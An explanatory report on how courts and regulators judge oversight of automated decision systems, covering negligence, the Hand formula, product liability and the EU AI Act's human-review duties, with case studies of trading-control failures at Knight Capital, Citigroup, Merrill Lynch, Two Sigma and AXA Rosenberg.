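# How courts and regulators judge whether oversight of automated decision systems was adequate

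## What makes oversight legally adequate or inadequate?

Oversight of an automated system is everything the person or firm responsible for it does to limit, watch, check, correct and stop it. For example, a firm that trades shares by computer caps the orders its software may send, and a driver keeps watching the road while the car steers itself. If someone is harmed because such a measure failed or was never taken, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the oversight was adequate.

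Judges and regulators assess oversight mostly under rules older than the technology, such as negligence, product liability and financial regulation, and under a few newer statutes that require a human to be able to step in. Courts have so far decided few cases about artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on liability for AI harms under English law. The taskforce expects judges to extend existing law by analogy, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. Old cases about keeping watch therefore still matter, including two of the best known, which concern barges.

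### The steps of a negligence claim

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person would take in the same position. In English law, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. American lists of these elements differ slightly. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the claimant was harmed, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The instruction omits duty because the judge decides whether the defendant owed one.

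A duty of care is seldom hard to establish for people who use an automated system. Californians owe one another ordinary care unless a court or statute makes an exception. A&O Shearman explain that an English radiologist owes the patient the same duty with or without software. Duty becomes doubtful further up the supply chain. The taskforce thinks the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. Duty can also depend on the kind of loss. In a 2019 case about a gas leak, California's highest court found no negligence duty to guard against purely economic losses.

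Whether anyone watched an automated system closely enough is a question of breach. Damage is usually clear, but causation can be strongly contested, since the claimant must show that the missing measure would have made a difference, and the system may leave no usable record of what it did. To show breach, the claimant points to a precaution that the defendant did not take (the "shoulda done" in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching notes, *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*) and says that a reasonable person would have taken it. Under the California instruction reproduced in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a person can be negligent by failing to act. The taskforce considers it likely to be negligent for a professional to leave an AI system's outputs unchecked, but that does not settle how much checking is needed.

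### The price of a precaution

American lawyers usually approach the question of how much care the law requires through an accident in New York Harbor. On 4 January 1944, a string of six barges broke loose after two men from a tug had adjusted the moorings. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near its bottom. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether the bargee's absence should reduce what the barge's owner recovered.

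Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution lacks care when

B < P × L

Hand noted that the harbor was crowded, the January days were short, and tugs were constantly moving barges because of wartime traffic. He also accepted that a bargee has to go ashore at times, because the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He held the owner responsible only for damage that a bargee could have prevented. A bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so the owner recovered the collision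 damage in full. But a bargee could have prevented the damage from the sinking, so the owner bore a third of it.

Suppose a company lets software open and close the gates of a reservoir above some workshops. Each year there is a 2% chance that a fault opens the gates at night and does $5 million of damage, so the expected loss (P × L) is 0.02 × $5,000,000, or $100,000 a year. A night operator who could halt the system at once would cost $60,000 a year. If the operator would catch every fault, this burden is smaller than the expected loss, and leaving the gates unmonitored at night is negligent.

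However, an operator who watches a system that almost never fails will miss some faults. Suppose this one would catch half of them. Staffing the post then removes only $50,000 of expected loss and costs $60,000, so the company no longer has to do it under the formula. Suppose also that a hard block, an automatic limit that the operator cannot override, costs $10,000 a year and prevents 80% of the floods, removing $80,000 of expected loss. With the block in place, $20,000 of expected loss remains, and the operator would save at most another $10,000. On these figures, the company is at fault if it has no block, but not for leaving the post unstaffed. The result depends on how often the operator would have noticed a fault, which is the figure a court is least likely to have.

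*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same comparison to AI. The burden is the cost of adding content filters, guardrails, or human review, or of barring an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools) from starting certain sub-agents.

Hand did not think anyone could do this arithmetic. Two years after the barge case, in a dispute about a truck that skidded on ice, Hand (1949), in *Moisan v. Loftus et al*, wrote that statistics on the probability are never available and that the possible injuries cannot be estimated even roughly. He called attempts to quantify them "illusory" and useful at most for showing which factor decides a given case. The modern American summary of the law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, omits the formula. Its section 3, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity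 and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in judging whether someone took reasonable care.

Even with accurate figures, the Hand formula has problems. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (Atiq, 2026) collects the standing criticisms that the formula puts a money value on life and limb, ignores the parties' wealth and aversion to risk, and ignores that the victims never agreed to the risk. A Jotwell review of the article, *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, adds the complaint that the formula lets an actor impose a risk freely when the burden of preventing it only slightly exceeds the expected harm. At the reservoir, before anyone thought of the block, that meant leaving the workshops exposed because the operator cost $10,000 more than the harm the post was expected to prevent.

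Atiq objects to adding up costs and benefits across people. In the 1970s Ford left an $11 safety feature out of its Pinto car and later argued that fitting it everywhere would have cost $137 million and avoided $49.5 million in harm. The jury still found Ford negligent. Atiq proposes that courts first compare the heaviest burden any one person would bear with the largest expected loss any one person faces, and then look at the totals. The proposal suits oversight because its cost is often spread thinly over many customers, while a failure may ruin one person. It is harder to test as an account of how the Pinto jurors reasoned, because juries don't give reasons for their verdicts.

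### What the rest of the trade does

A defendant will often answer that nobody else in the business took the precaution either. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper*, which had the same owner, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the only radios on the tugs were the masters' own and did not work. The owner had neither supplied nor supervised them, but could point out that only one coastal line equipped its tugs with radios.

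Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, still held the owner liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts ultimately decide what care requires. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and the only way to learn of some dangers. The case did not require this famous passage, because Hand also found that there was no custom. Some tugs had radios and others did not.

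Under the New Mexico Uniform Jury Instructions, compliance with industry customs or standards is evidence of ordinary care but is not conclusive. Custom carries more weight in English cases against professionals, where judges ask whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted the same way. That standard also changes, and the taskforce thinks a radiologist might be negligent for not using an AI tool that would have found the cancer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an awkward result, in which standards of care shift toward the better tool while the duty stays with a human who can supervise only so much.

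### Four standards, and what each one judges

Reasonable care is one of four standards that recur in disputes over oversight.

| Standard | What the court or regulator examines | Must someone suffer harm first? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Process: what the defendant did or failed to do | Yes |
| "Reasonably designed" controls | Process: the firm's controls and procedures | No |
| Product defect | Product: the design, whatever care went into it | Yes |
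| Statutory human review | Process, and partly product: whether a person could really change the result | No |

The phrase "reasonably designed" comes from financial regulation. FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms, requires each firm under its rule *3110. Supervision* to run a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law. The US market access rule uses the same words for controls on automated orders. A regulator can therefore penalise weak controls before they cost anyone money, and a loss does not by itself prove that the controls were weak. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that, similarly, the lack of adequate automated systems was itself the offence in Australia's enforcement cases against the bank Westpac and the casino operator Crown.

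Product liability focuses on the product more than on the firm's conduct. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a case about a construction loader, the California Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to prove the manufacturer was careless. A design is defective under *Barker* if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer with an excellent safety department can therefore still lose over one badly designed alarm. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, a 2018 California ruling held that a manufacturer generally cannot cite industry practice to show that it acted reasonably, though the practice may be relevant to whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

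Statutory duties of human review are the newest of the four. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to enable people to understand the system, resist automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer), interpret and override the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. EU data-protection law also requires human review of some automated decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring a human who is capable of oversight, not merely present, and warns that a regulator is no better placed than a client to verify that capability.

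A bad outcome alone is not enough under any of the four. English law comes closer to that with its "non-delegable duty". The taskforce's view is that a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought from a supplier, even if the trust had taken every reasonable step to keep the patient safe.

Failing to meet one standard can also count as failing to meet another. American courts may treat an unexcused violation of a statute as a breach of the duty of care, and in New Mexico, following industry custom does not excuse such a violation.

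### How much a case proves

A jury's verdict settles one dispute and binds no other court. It mainly shows that a particular group of people found a particular story convincing. The judge's decision on whether to let a jury decide the case is better evidence of the law. In *Moisan*, the trial judge thought the evidence of gross negligence was too weak for any jury and took the question away, and the appeals court agreed.

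An appellate ruling binds the courts below it only on the point it decided. In the barge case, Hand required an attendant during daylight working hours and expressly left open whether one was needed at night. Courts also decide many appeals before the facts have been proved. When the English Court of Appeal considered in 2021 whether a shipbroker owed a duty to workers in a Bangladeshi scrapyard, it held only that the claim was arguable. The Illinois Supreme Court similarly ruled that a jury could find a lighter maker negligent for not childproofing its product, but the parties then settled, so the case is good authority for sending such a question to a jury but weak authority on how the jury should answer it.

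Much of the law on trading controls rests on settled orders, which are findings that a regulator publishes and a firm accepts without a trial, often without admitting them. A settled order is good evidence of how the regulator reads its own rule and which gaps it will punish, but no judge has tested the facts or that reading, and the firm may have paid simply to end the matter. A complaint, such as the one California filed against OpenAI over its AI agents in November 2026, is weaker evidence still because it contains only one side's allegations. The taskforce's statement doesn't bind courts either, but judges will probably read it with interest because, as *FutureProof* (Mills & Reeve, 2026) describes, little judicial authority exists.

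### Judging by what was knowable

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Oversight cases are prone to this bias because by the time of the trial, everyone knows which of many alarms mattered. The legal safeguard is to judge conduct on what a reasonable person could have known at the time. Zipursky (2009) notes that section 3 of the Restatement uses the word "foreseeable" twice, to qualify both the likelihood of harm (P) and its severity (L), so both are judged by what could be foreseen beforehand.

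Hand's handling of the tugs is a good example of judging without hindsight. He acknowledged that the evening forecast had "scarcely foretold" a gale as bad as the one that came. His best evidence was that four other tows on the same coast had put in to shelter after the milder morning forecast or its equivalent, before anyone knew the outcome. He gave less weight to the *Hooper* master's admission that he too would have turned back, because the lawyer's question had described the forecast as a "storm warning".

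The test covers what the defendant could have known, which can be much more than what it knew. The two masters heard no forecast, but their employer lost because working radios would have supplied one. A firm also cannot narrow the test with its own paperwork. *Law at the Speed of AI* stresses that foreseeability is objective, and a document the defendant drafted does not determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

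Product liability law can be harsher on defendants who honestly did not know of a risk. Under the New Mexico Uniform Jury Instructions, jurors in strict-liability cases judge a risk by how a prudent person with full knowledge of it would act. California is more lenient about missing warnings. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court allowed asbestos makers to present evidence that even leading scientists could not have known of the danger when the products were sold.

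## Which controls did regulators find missing when trading systems failed?

Firms automated share trading early, and the published record of failed oversight there is unusually detailed. After Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012, and after a Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong box in 2022, investigators published what each of the firm's controls had and had not stopped.

### What the rules require

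A broker connected directly to an exchange can send orders much faster than anyone can read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had this in mind when it adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC (2010) gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which adds up to $720 million of orders if nobody notices for two minutes. Some brokers at the time let customers trade under the broker's identifier with no prior checks, a practice the industry called naked access.

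The rule requires a broker to have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its access. In particular, the broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. The SEC concluded that these checks have to be automatic and happen before an order reaches the exchange. The credit and capital checks also have to count orders as the firm sends them, since exposure can build up too quickly to wait for completed trades.

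The SEC let brokers set their own limits, since a broker with retail customers can reasonably have different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. But the SEC expected brokers to keep checking that their limits were still appropriate. They must also review the whole system at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that it complies.

In the EU, similar duties come from MiFID II, a directive on financial markets, and from RTS 6, the detailed standards under it. The UK kept both in substance after leaving the EU. The *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, summarises the MiFID II duties. A firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders, test its systems fully before using them, and monitor all its trading in real time with enough trained staff. It must also have "kill functionality",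 a control that cancels every unexecuted order at once. Each year it must assess its compliance and write a validation report.

British firms also owe their regulators general duties. The FCA's Principle 2 requires due skill, care and diligence, and its Principle 3 requires reasonable care to organise and control the business, with adequate risk management. Very similar duties appear in the *Final Notice* (2024) on the same incident from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Such broad wording lets a regulator fault something that no technical standard specifies, like the layout of a warning box.

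The UK's specific rule on algorithmic trading is worded more strictly than the American one. It requires effective controls "to ensure" that trading systems prevent erroneous orders, whereas the SEC requires only controls reasonably designed to do so. Under a literal reading, a single erroneous order on the market could breach the UK rule. In their cases against Citigroup, both UK regulators pointed to particular controls that were missing or badly set, rather than relying on that reading.

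### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The main source on its trading failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router received a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent was filled. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete.

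This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the old code. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme, reusing the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician copied the new software to only seven of the router's eight servers. A second technician didn't check the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

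At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of Knight staff e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server ran the old code. It kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full, because the part of Knight's system that recorded completed orders didn't pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions covering 397 million shares. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers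 started running Power Peg too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on shares it had never meant to buy or sell. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

People at Knight were watching. At the open, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. They saw it on the firm's main risk monitoring tool, PMON, which had several defects:

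- It showed positions only after the trades had happened.
- It did not display the limit for each account, so the person at the screen had to know it already.
- It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure.
- It lagged when volumes were high, and its reports became inaccurate.
- It had no connection to order entry and so could not stop anything.

The account that held Knight's unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but the positions reached about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times as much. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the positions were coming from. The router kept sending orders while staff watched the screen. The SEC held that Knight broke the rule on capital limits by relying on tools that could not block an order.

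The SEC also found that the firm lacked controls more directly related to the fault. The firm did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it, a check that would have exposed the problem. Its technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so they tried to repair it instead. The SEC noted that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

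That double-check is an extreme case for the Hand formula. Suppose it cost $1,000 each time and always caught a missed server. It would be worth doing if a missed server caused a $460 million loss more than once in 460,000 installations. The SEC did not make this calculation. In an ordinary negligence claim, the $460 million figure would be too high, because most of the loss fell on Knight itself and a claimant cannot sue over the defendant's own losses. The market access rule covers a broker's own losses as well as harm to others, since one of its purposes is to stop brokers endangering their own finances.

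Knight's own reviews had missed all of this. When the rule came in, the compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight desk accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The chief executive's annual certificate was defective too, because it confirmed that the firm had "processes" to comply but not that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintended drafting error but still counted it as a violation. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

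### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London broker had many of the controls that Knight lacked, including automatic limits that rejected orders before they reached the market. On a UK public holiday, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

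The trader checked the size in only one field on the screen, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could either override all the soft warnings at once or cancel everything, and chose to override them without scrolling down. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, cancelled some of the orders. A final box then displayed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked OK.

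| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading algorithm did not accept orders (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders stayed live until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sold shares before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

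Citigroup sold so little of the basket partly because the trader, for reasons unrelated to catching errors, had chosen an algorithm that spreads each order over the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Both regulators put most weight on one missing control, a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by the day of the incident its limit was $4 billion. That block would have cancelled the entire $444 billion basket. London had only a soft block, at $100 million. The basket triggered it, but the data feed was down, which also made the figure the trader checked unreliable. The warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" was the firm's term for the basket's total value). The PRA adds that this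 message was at the bottom of the list of 711.

Another hard block cancelled orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it didn't cover orders sent through Citigroup's algorithms, only those sent straight to an exchange. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped every order in the basket if it had covered them.

In their notices, the PRA reports that 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, while the FCA reports that hard blocks stopped 58 orders. Both figures can be correct if some orders exceeded the limits on both value and number of shares, and so produced two warnings each.

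#### The warning box

The FCA found that the design of Citigroup's warning box was itself a breach. The box mixed hard and soft warnings in one list, and traders could dismiss every soft warning without reading beyond the first 18 lines. The FCA said a well-designed box makes a trader pause and review the order.

A soft block relies on the operator to treat it as unusual, which is harder when the warning box appears all the time. According to the PRA's notice, in an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk told Citigroup that the box came up frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The PRA also reported that, earlier that year, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate. Both facts weaken any argument that the soft blocks were a serious second line of defence.

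#### The people watching

Two teams should have noticed the orders after the trader sent them. The desk that normally monitored internal trading was on scheduled leave and had handed the job at 08:48 to a desk that mostly looked after outside clients. Eight minutes later, the second desk received 284 on-screen alerts, each for an order above $25 million. The PRA notes that the screen linked them all to one desk and one trader. Nobody on the second desk escalated the alerts, and as the market fell, they called others in the firm and read the newswires to find out why.

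The other team used a system that, according to the PRA, filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The FCA gives the same figures, but in parts of its notice it calls these alerts "information alerts", the term it also uses for the 284 large-order alerts on the other desk's screen. The PRA's description is clearer, although its notice uses the same label once. The team e-mailed a warning at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

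By then the trader had dealt with the error. At 09:07 the trader had seen on a separate risk screen a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one, and had gone back to find the mistake. The cancellation took several attempts while the market was falling and went through at 09:10:30, but neither regulator listed the stop control among the failings. Citigroup's weakness was in noticing that it needed to stop, whereas Knight's staff had noticed within minutes but had no instructions on when to disconnect.

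The PRA looked at a longer period than the FCA, from April 2018 to May 2022, and found problems unrelated to the mistyped order. Citigroup tested each trading system separately and never followed an order through all of them. In January 2021, technicians switched off a duplicate check in the order router, and a software bug switched off other controls with it. That May, the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock, over a million in total. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring teams did, because the disabled controls had not alerted them.

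Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings. It paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA judged the firm more harshly because it and the firm's own auditors had criticised the controls for years.

### Limits too high to work

A firm can have the right kind of control but set its limit too high to be effective. Merrill Lynch used four hard blocks on its orders, covering the number of shares, the value, the price, and duplicates. For one stock that normally traded around 79,000 shares a day, it allowed up to 5 million shares in a single order, or about three months of normal trading. Other trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill cut those limits to 50,000 after the investigation began.

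The SEC found that erroneous orders from Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one case, the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell over 99% in less than two seconds.

Merrill reviewed its controls periodically. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes how those reviews confirmed that the controls were in place and working, but didn't consider whether limits that high could be effective. Knight's compliance department had made the same mistake. Senior managers in Merrill's business units had chosen many of the limits, and they had an obvious interest in not having their orders rejected. Cadwalader's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* (2016) also lists controls that the order found missing for bonds and other fixed-income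 securities. Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

Citigroup had also set some of its limits badly. Its hard block on single orders was set at $2 billion, which both UK regulators considered too high. Another control suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved a certain percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders.

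It is hard to derive a correct order limit from these cases. After the incident, Citigroup lowered its limit on single orders to $250 million, and the FCA described the firm's changes as sufficient to prevent a similar incident. Yet the same limit applied to most of Merrill's institutional share orders in 2011, and SEC Actions gives it as an example of a limit too high to be effective. The two firms ran different businesses with different controls around the limit, so the regulators' judgments may be consistent. The $4 billion basket limit that London copied from New York is nearly 70 times the size of the sale the trader intended. A mistaken $3 billion basket would pass it, and Citigroup would have to rely on its other blocks. The SEC's comparison with a stock's normal trading volume is more useful than any fixed sum because it ties the limit to the size of an ordinary order.

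### What regulators accepted

The regulators treated the control failures, not the human mistakes, as the breach. The PRA calls the trader's typing error the "immediate cause" of the incident and then asks why the firm's controls did not stop it. It expects order-entry systems to block manual errors, so a firm must plan for staff who mistype and click through warnings.

Regulators did not require every control to work perfectly. The FCA recorded that four of Citigroup's automatic controls had operated as designed and suspended $163 billion of orders. The SEC acknowledged that Knight had checks against erroneous orders earlier in its systems, but these did not help Knight because the fault was in the router, which came after them. Soft blocks are also acceptable. The SEC suggested in 2010 that brokers might want warnings as they approached a limit, in addition to the hard limit.

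Firms that had not just had an accident provide better evidence of which controls regulators accept. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, through their self-assessments under RTS 6, data requests and meetings. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, in most cases adjusted to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order could not leave the firm if it breached a limit.

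The FCA also praised practices that would have helped Knight. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly and in phases, with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. When they moved a well-established algorithm to a new market, many reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one. In market abuse surveillance, some reviewed random samples of closed alerts again.

The FCA's criticisms were mostly about people and paperwork. Some firms had not made clear who was responsible for a control. Some had compliance staff who did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders, and some tested against too narrow a range of market conditions. At some firms, a few employees handled a large volume of market-abuse alerts, a milder form of the staffing problem at Citigroup. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and, where it thought necessary, required the firm to formally confirm its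 progress.

Still, an adequate rating in this review is weaker evidence of sound controls than the same rating after a failure, because the FCA relied heavily on the firms' own documents. Merrill's internal reviews had also concluded that its controls were functioning.

In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published guidance titled *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It drew on a 2024 check of pre-trade controls across the EU. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* traces that check to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, whose exchanges were among those that received Citigroup's orders. The briefing covers testing, governance and outsourced systems, and touches on the use of AI in trading.

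According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still counts as algorithmic when people intervene, as long as a computer sets at least one feature of the order for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by adding a person to the process. Citigroup's basket would count as algorithmic trading because, although a trader chose it, an algorithm decided when to sell each slice. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

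### Is there always a missing control?

In these orders, investigators always find something missing, partly because they can work backwards from an accident to a check that would have stopped it. A firm that wants to settle has little reason to argue that the check would have looked pointless the day before. Regulators also rarely publish notices about firms that had the same gap but avoided an accident, so the cases show little about how common the gaps were.

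The main findings still hold despite this objection, because the missing controls were already required or in use before the accidents. The market access rule required automatic capital limits that could block orders, and the SEC dated Knight's violation from July 2011, more than a year before the router failed on 1 August 2012, so Knight would have been in breach even without the failure. Other parts of Knight had written procedures for installing code, and one of its trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. At Citigroup, the missing block had been running in New York for nine years, and the FCA calculated the fine from the relevant desks' revenue since May 2013, when New York got the block. Neither firm could easily claim that nobody had thought of the precaution or that it was impractical.

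Cost is another answer. Citigroup had added both missing hard blocks by 13 May, eleven days after the incident, which suggests that they were never expensive. But a company in a crisis will quickly do things that it would reasonably have put off before. American federal courts generally do not let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to repairs made after an accident, partly because this would discourage repairs. Regulators can mention the repairs freely, but the New York block is better evidence here.

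The hindsight objection has more force against some of the smaller findings. Citigroup had a good reason to loosen its price control in March 2020. The FCA found that the old 5% setting would have reduced the sales on the day, and the PRA found that it would have reduced them significantly, but neither estimated by how much. It is fairer to criticize Citigroup for not reviewing a temporary setting for over two years, which a supervisor could have pointed out at any time without knowing the outcome.

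Knight's 97 e-mails are the most doubtful example. They were automated messages that staff did not normally read, about a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, and they look like chances to prevent a disaster only in hindsight. The SEC acknowledged that Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and wrote only that building them into the firm's monitoring "could have prevented" the events. The case against Knight would have been much weaker if the e-mails had been the only problem.

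## When does an ignored warning turn imperfect oversight into a breach?

Knight's 97 e-mails were weak evidence because nobody at the firm was supposed to read them. A warning is much stronger evidence once it reaches someone who understands it and can act. Lawyers call a warning sign a red flag if a responsible person saw it, or should have seen it, and had to act on it. Claimants look for red flags early, as California did in its complaint against OpenAI.

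### How a warning changes what care requires

In negligence, a warning mainly changes what a reasonable person can foresee. At the reservoir described earlier, a hard block left so little risk that the company did not need a night operator. Suppose the company then reads in its logs that the gates have twice started to open without a command, and an engineer raises the yearly chance of a fault from 2% to 20%. The expected loss rises from $100,000 a year to $1 million. The block still prevents 80% of the floods, leaving an expected loss of $200,000, and an operator who catches half of the remaining faults would save $100,000 at a cost of $60,000. The company can no longer reasonably leave the post empty.

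The company also has less time. Calling the engineer out at once might cost $5,000 more than waiting six months for the annual service, but waiting would expose the workshops to $100,000 of expected loss, even with the block in place.

A company can be negligent without actually knowing about a problem, but knowing can increase what it has to pay, as it did when the PRA fined Citigroup after years of warnings. In California, a claimant who proves malice can win punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Consciously disregarding other people's safety can count as malice. A company generally has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the conduct. A federal jury in Miami awarded punitive damages against Tesla in 2025.

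### Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell for clients. By March 2019 its staff had noticed that people could change the settings of some models without proper control. The SEC (2025) found that the firm did not address the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which cost some clients about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid that sum and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

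Two Sigma's staff had warned that somebody could do exactly what the employee did, and such a close match between warning and harm makes it hard for the firm to blame the employee alone. At Knight, the SEC relied on a looser match, an earlier accident on a different desk. The SEC treated Two Sigma's failure to deal reasonably with a known weakness as a breach of its duty to its clients, and separately faulted its supervision and its lack of written procedures. The head of enforcement said that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". That is plainly right about a delay of more than four years, but it leaves open whether six months would be too long.

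AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment manager, fixed the flaw in its model much faster but hid it. One part of the model measured risks that affect many shares at once, such as trouble in one industry, and another part, the Optimizer, weighed those risks when choosing a portfolio. Some figures reached the Optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, and in April 2007 two programmers failed to convert them to the same scale. The Optimizer could read a 5% risk as 0.05% and give it almost no weight.

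According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), an employee found an error in the firm's model in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. A senior official told staff to keep quiet and leave the code alone until the next version. A London team was already testing the model because clients had complained about their exposure to certain industries, but staff who knew about the error kept it from the team until September. In October, the official told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm's own policy required staff to tell top management about any breakdown in controls that lost $25,000 or more. AXA Rosenberg did not tell the SEC about the error until March 2010, on the day SEC examiners arrived.

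| | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Staff identified the flaw | June 2009 | By March 2019 |
| Firm addressed it | September to November 2009 | August 2023 |
| Repaid to clients | $217 million | $165 million |
| Penalty on the firm | $25 million | $90 million |

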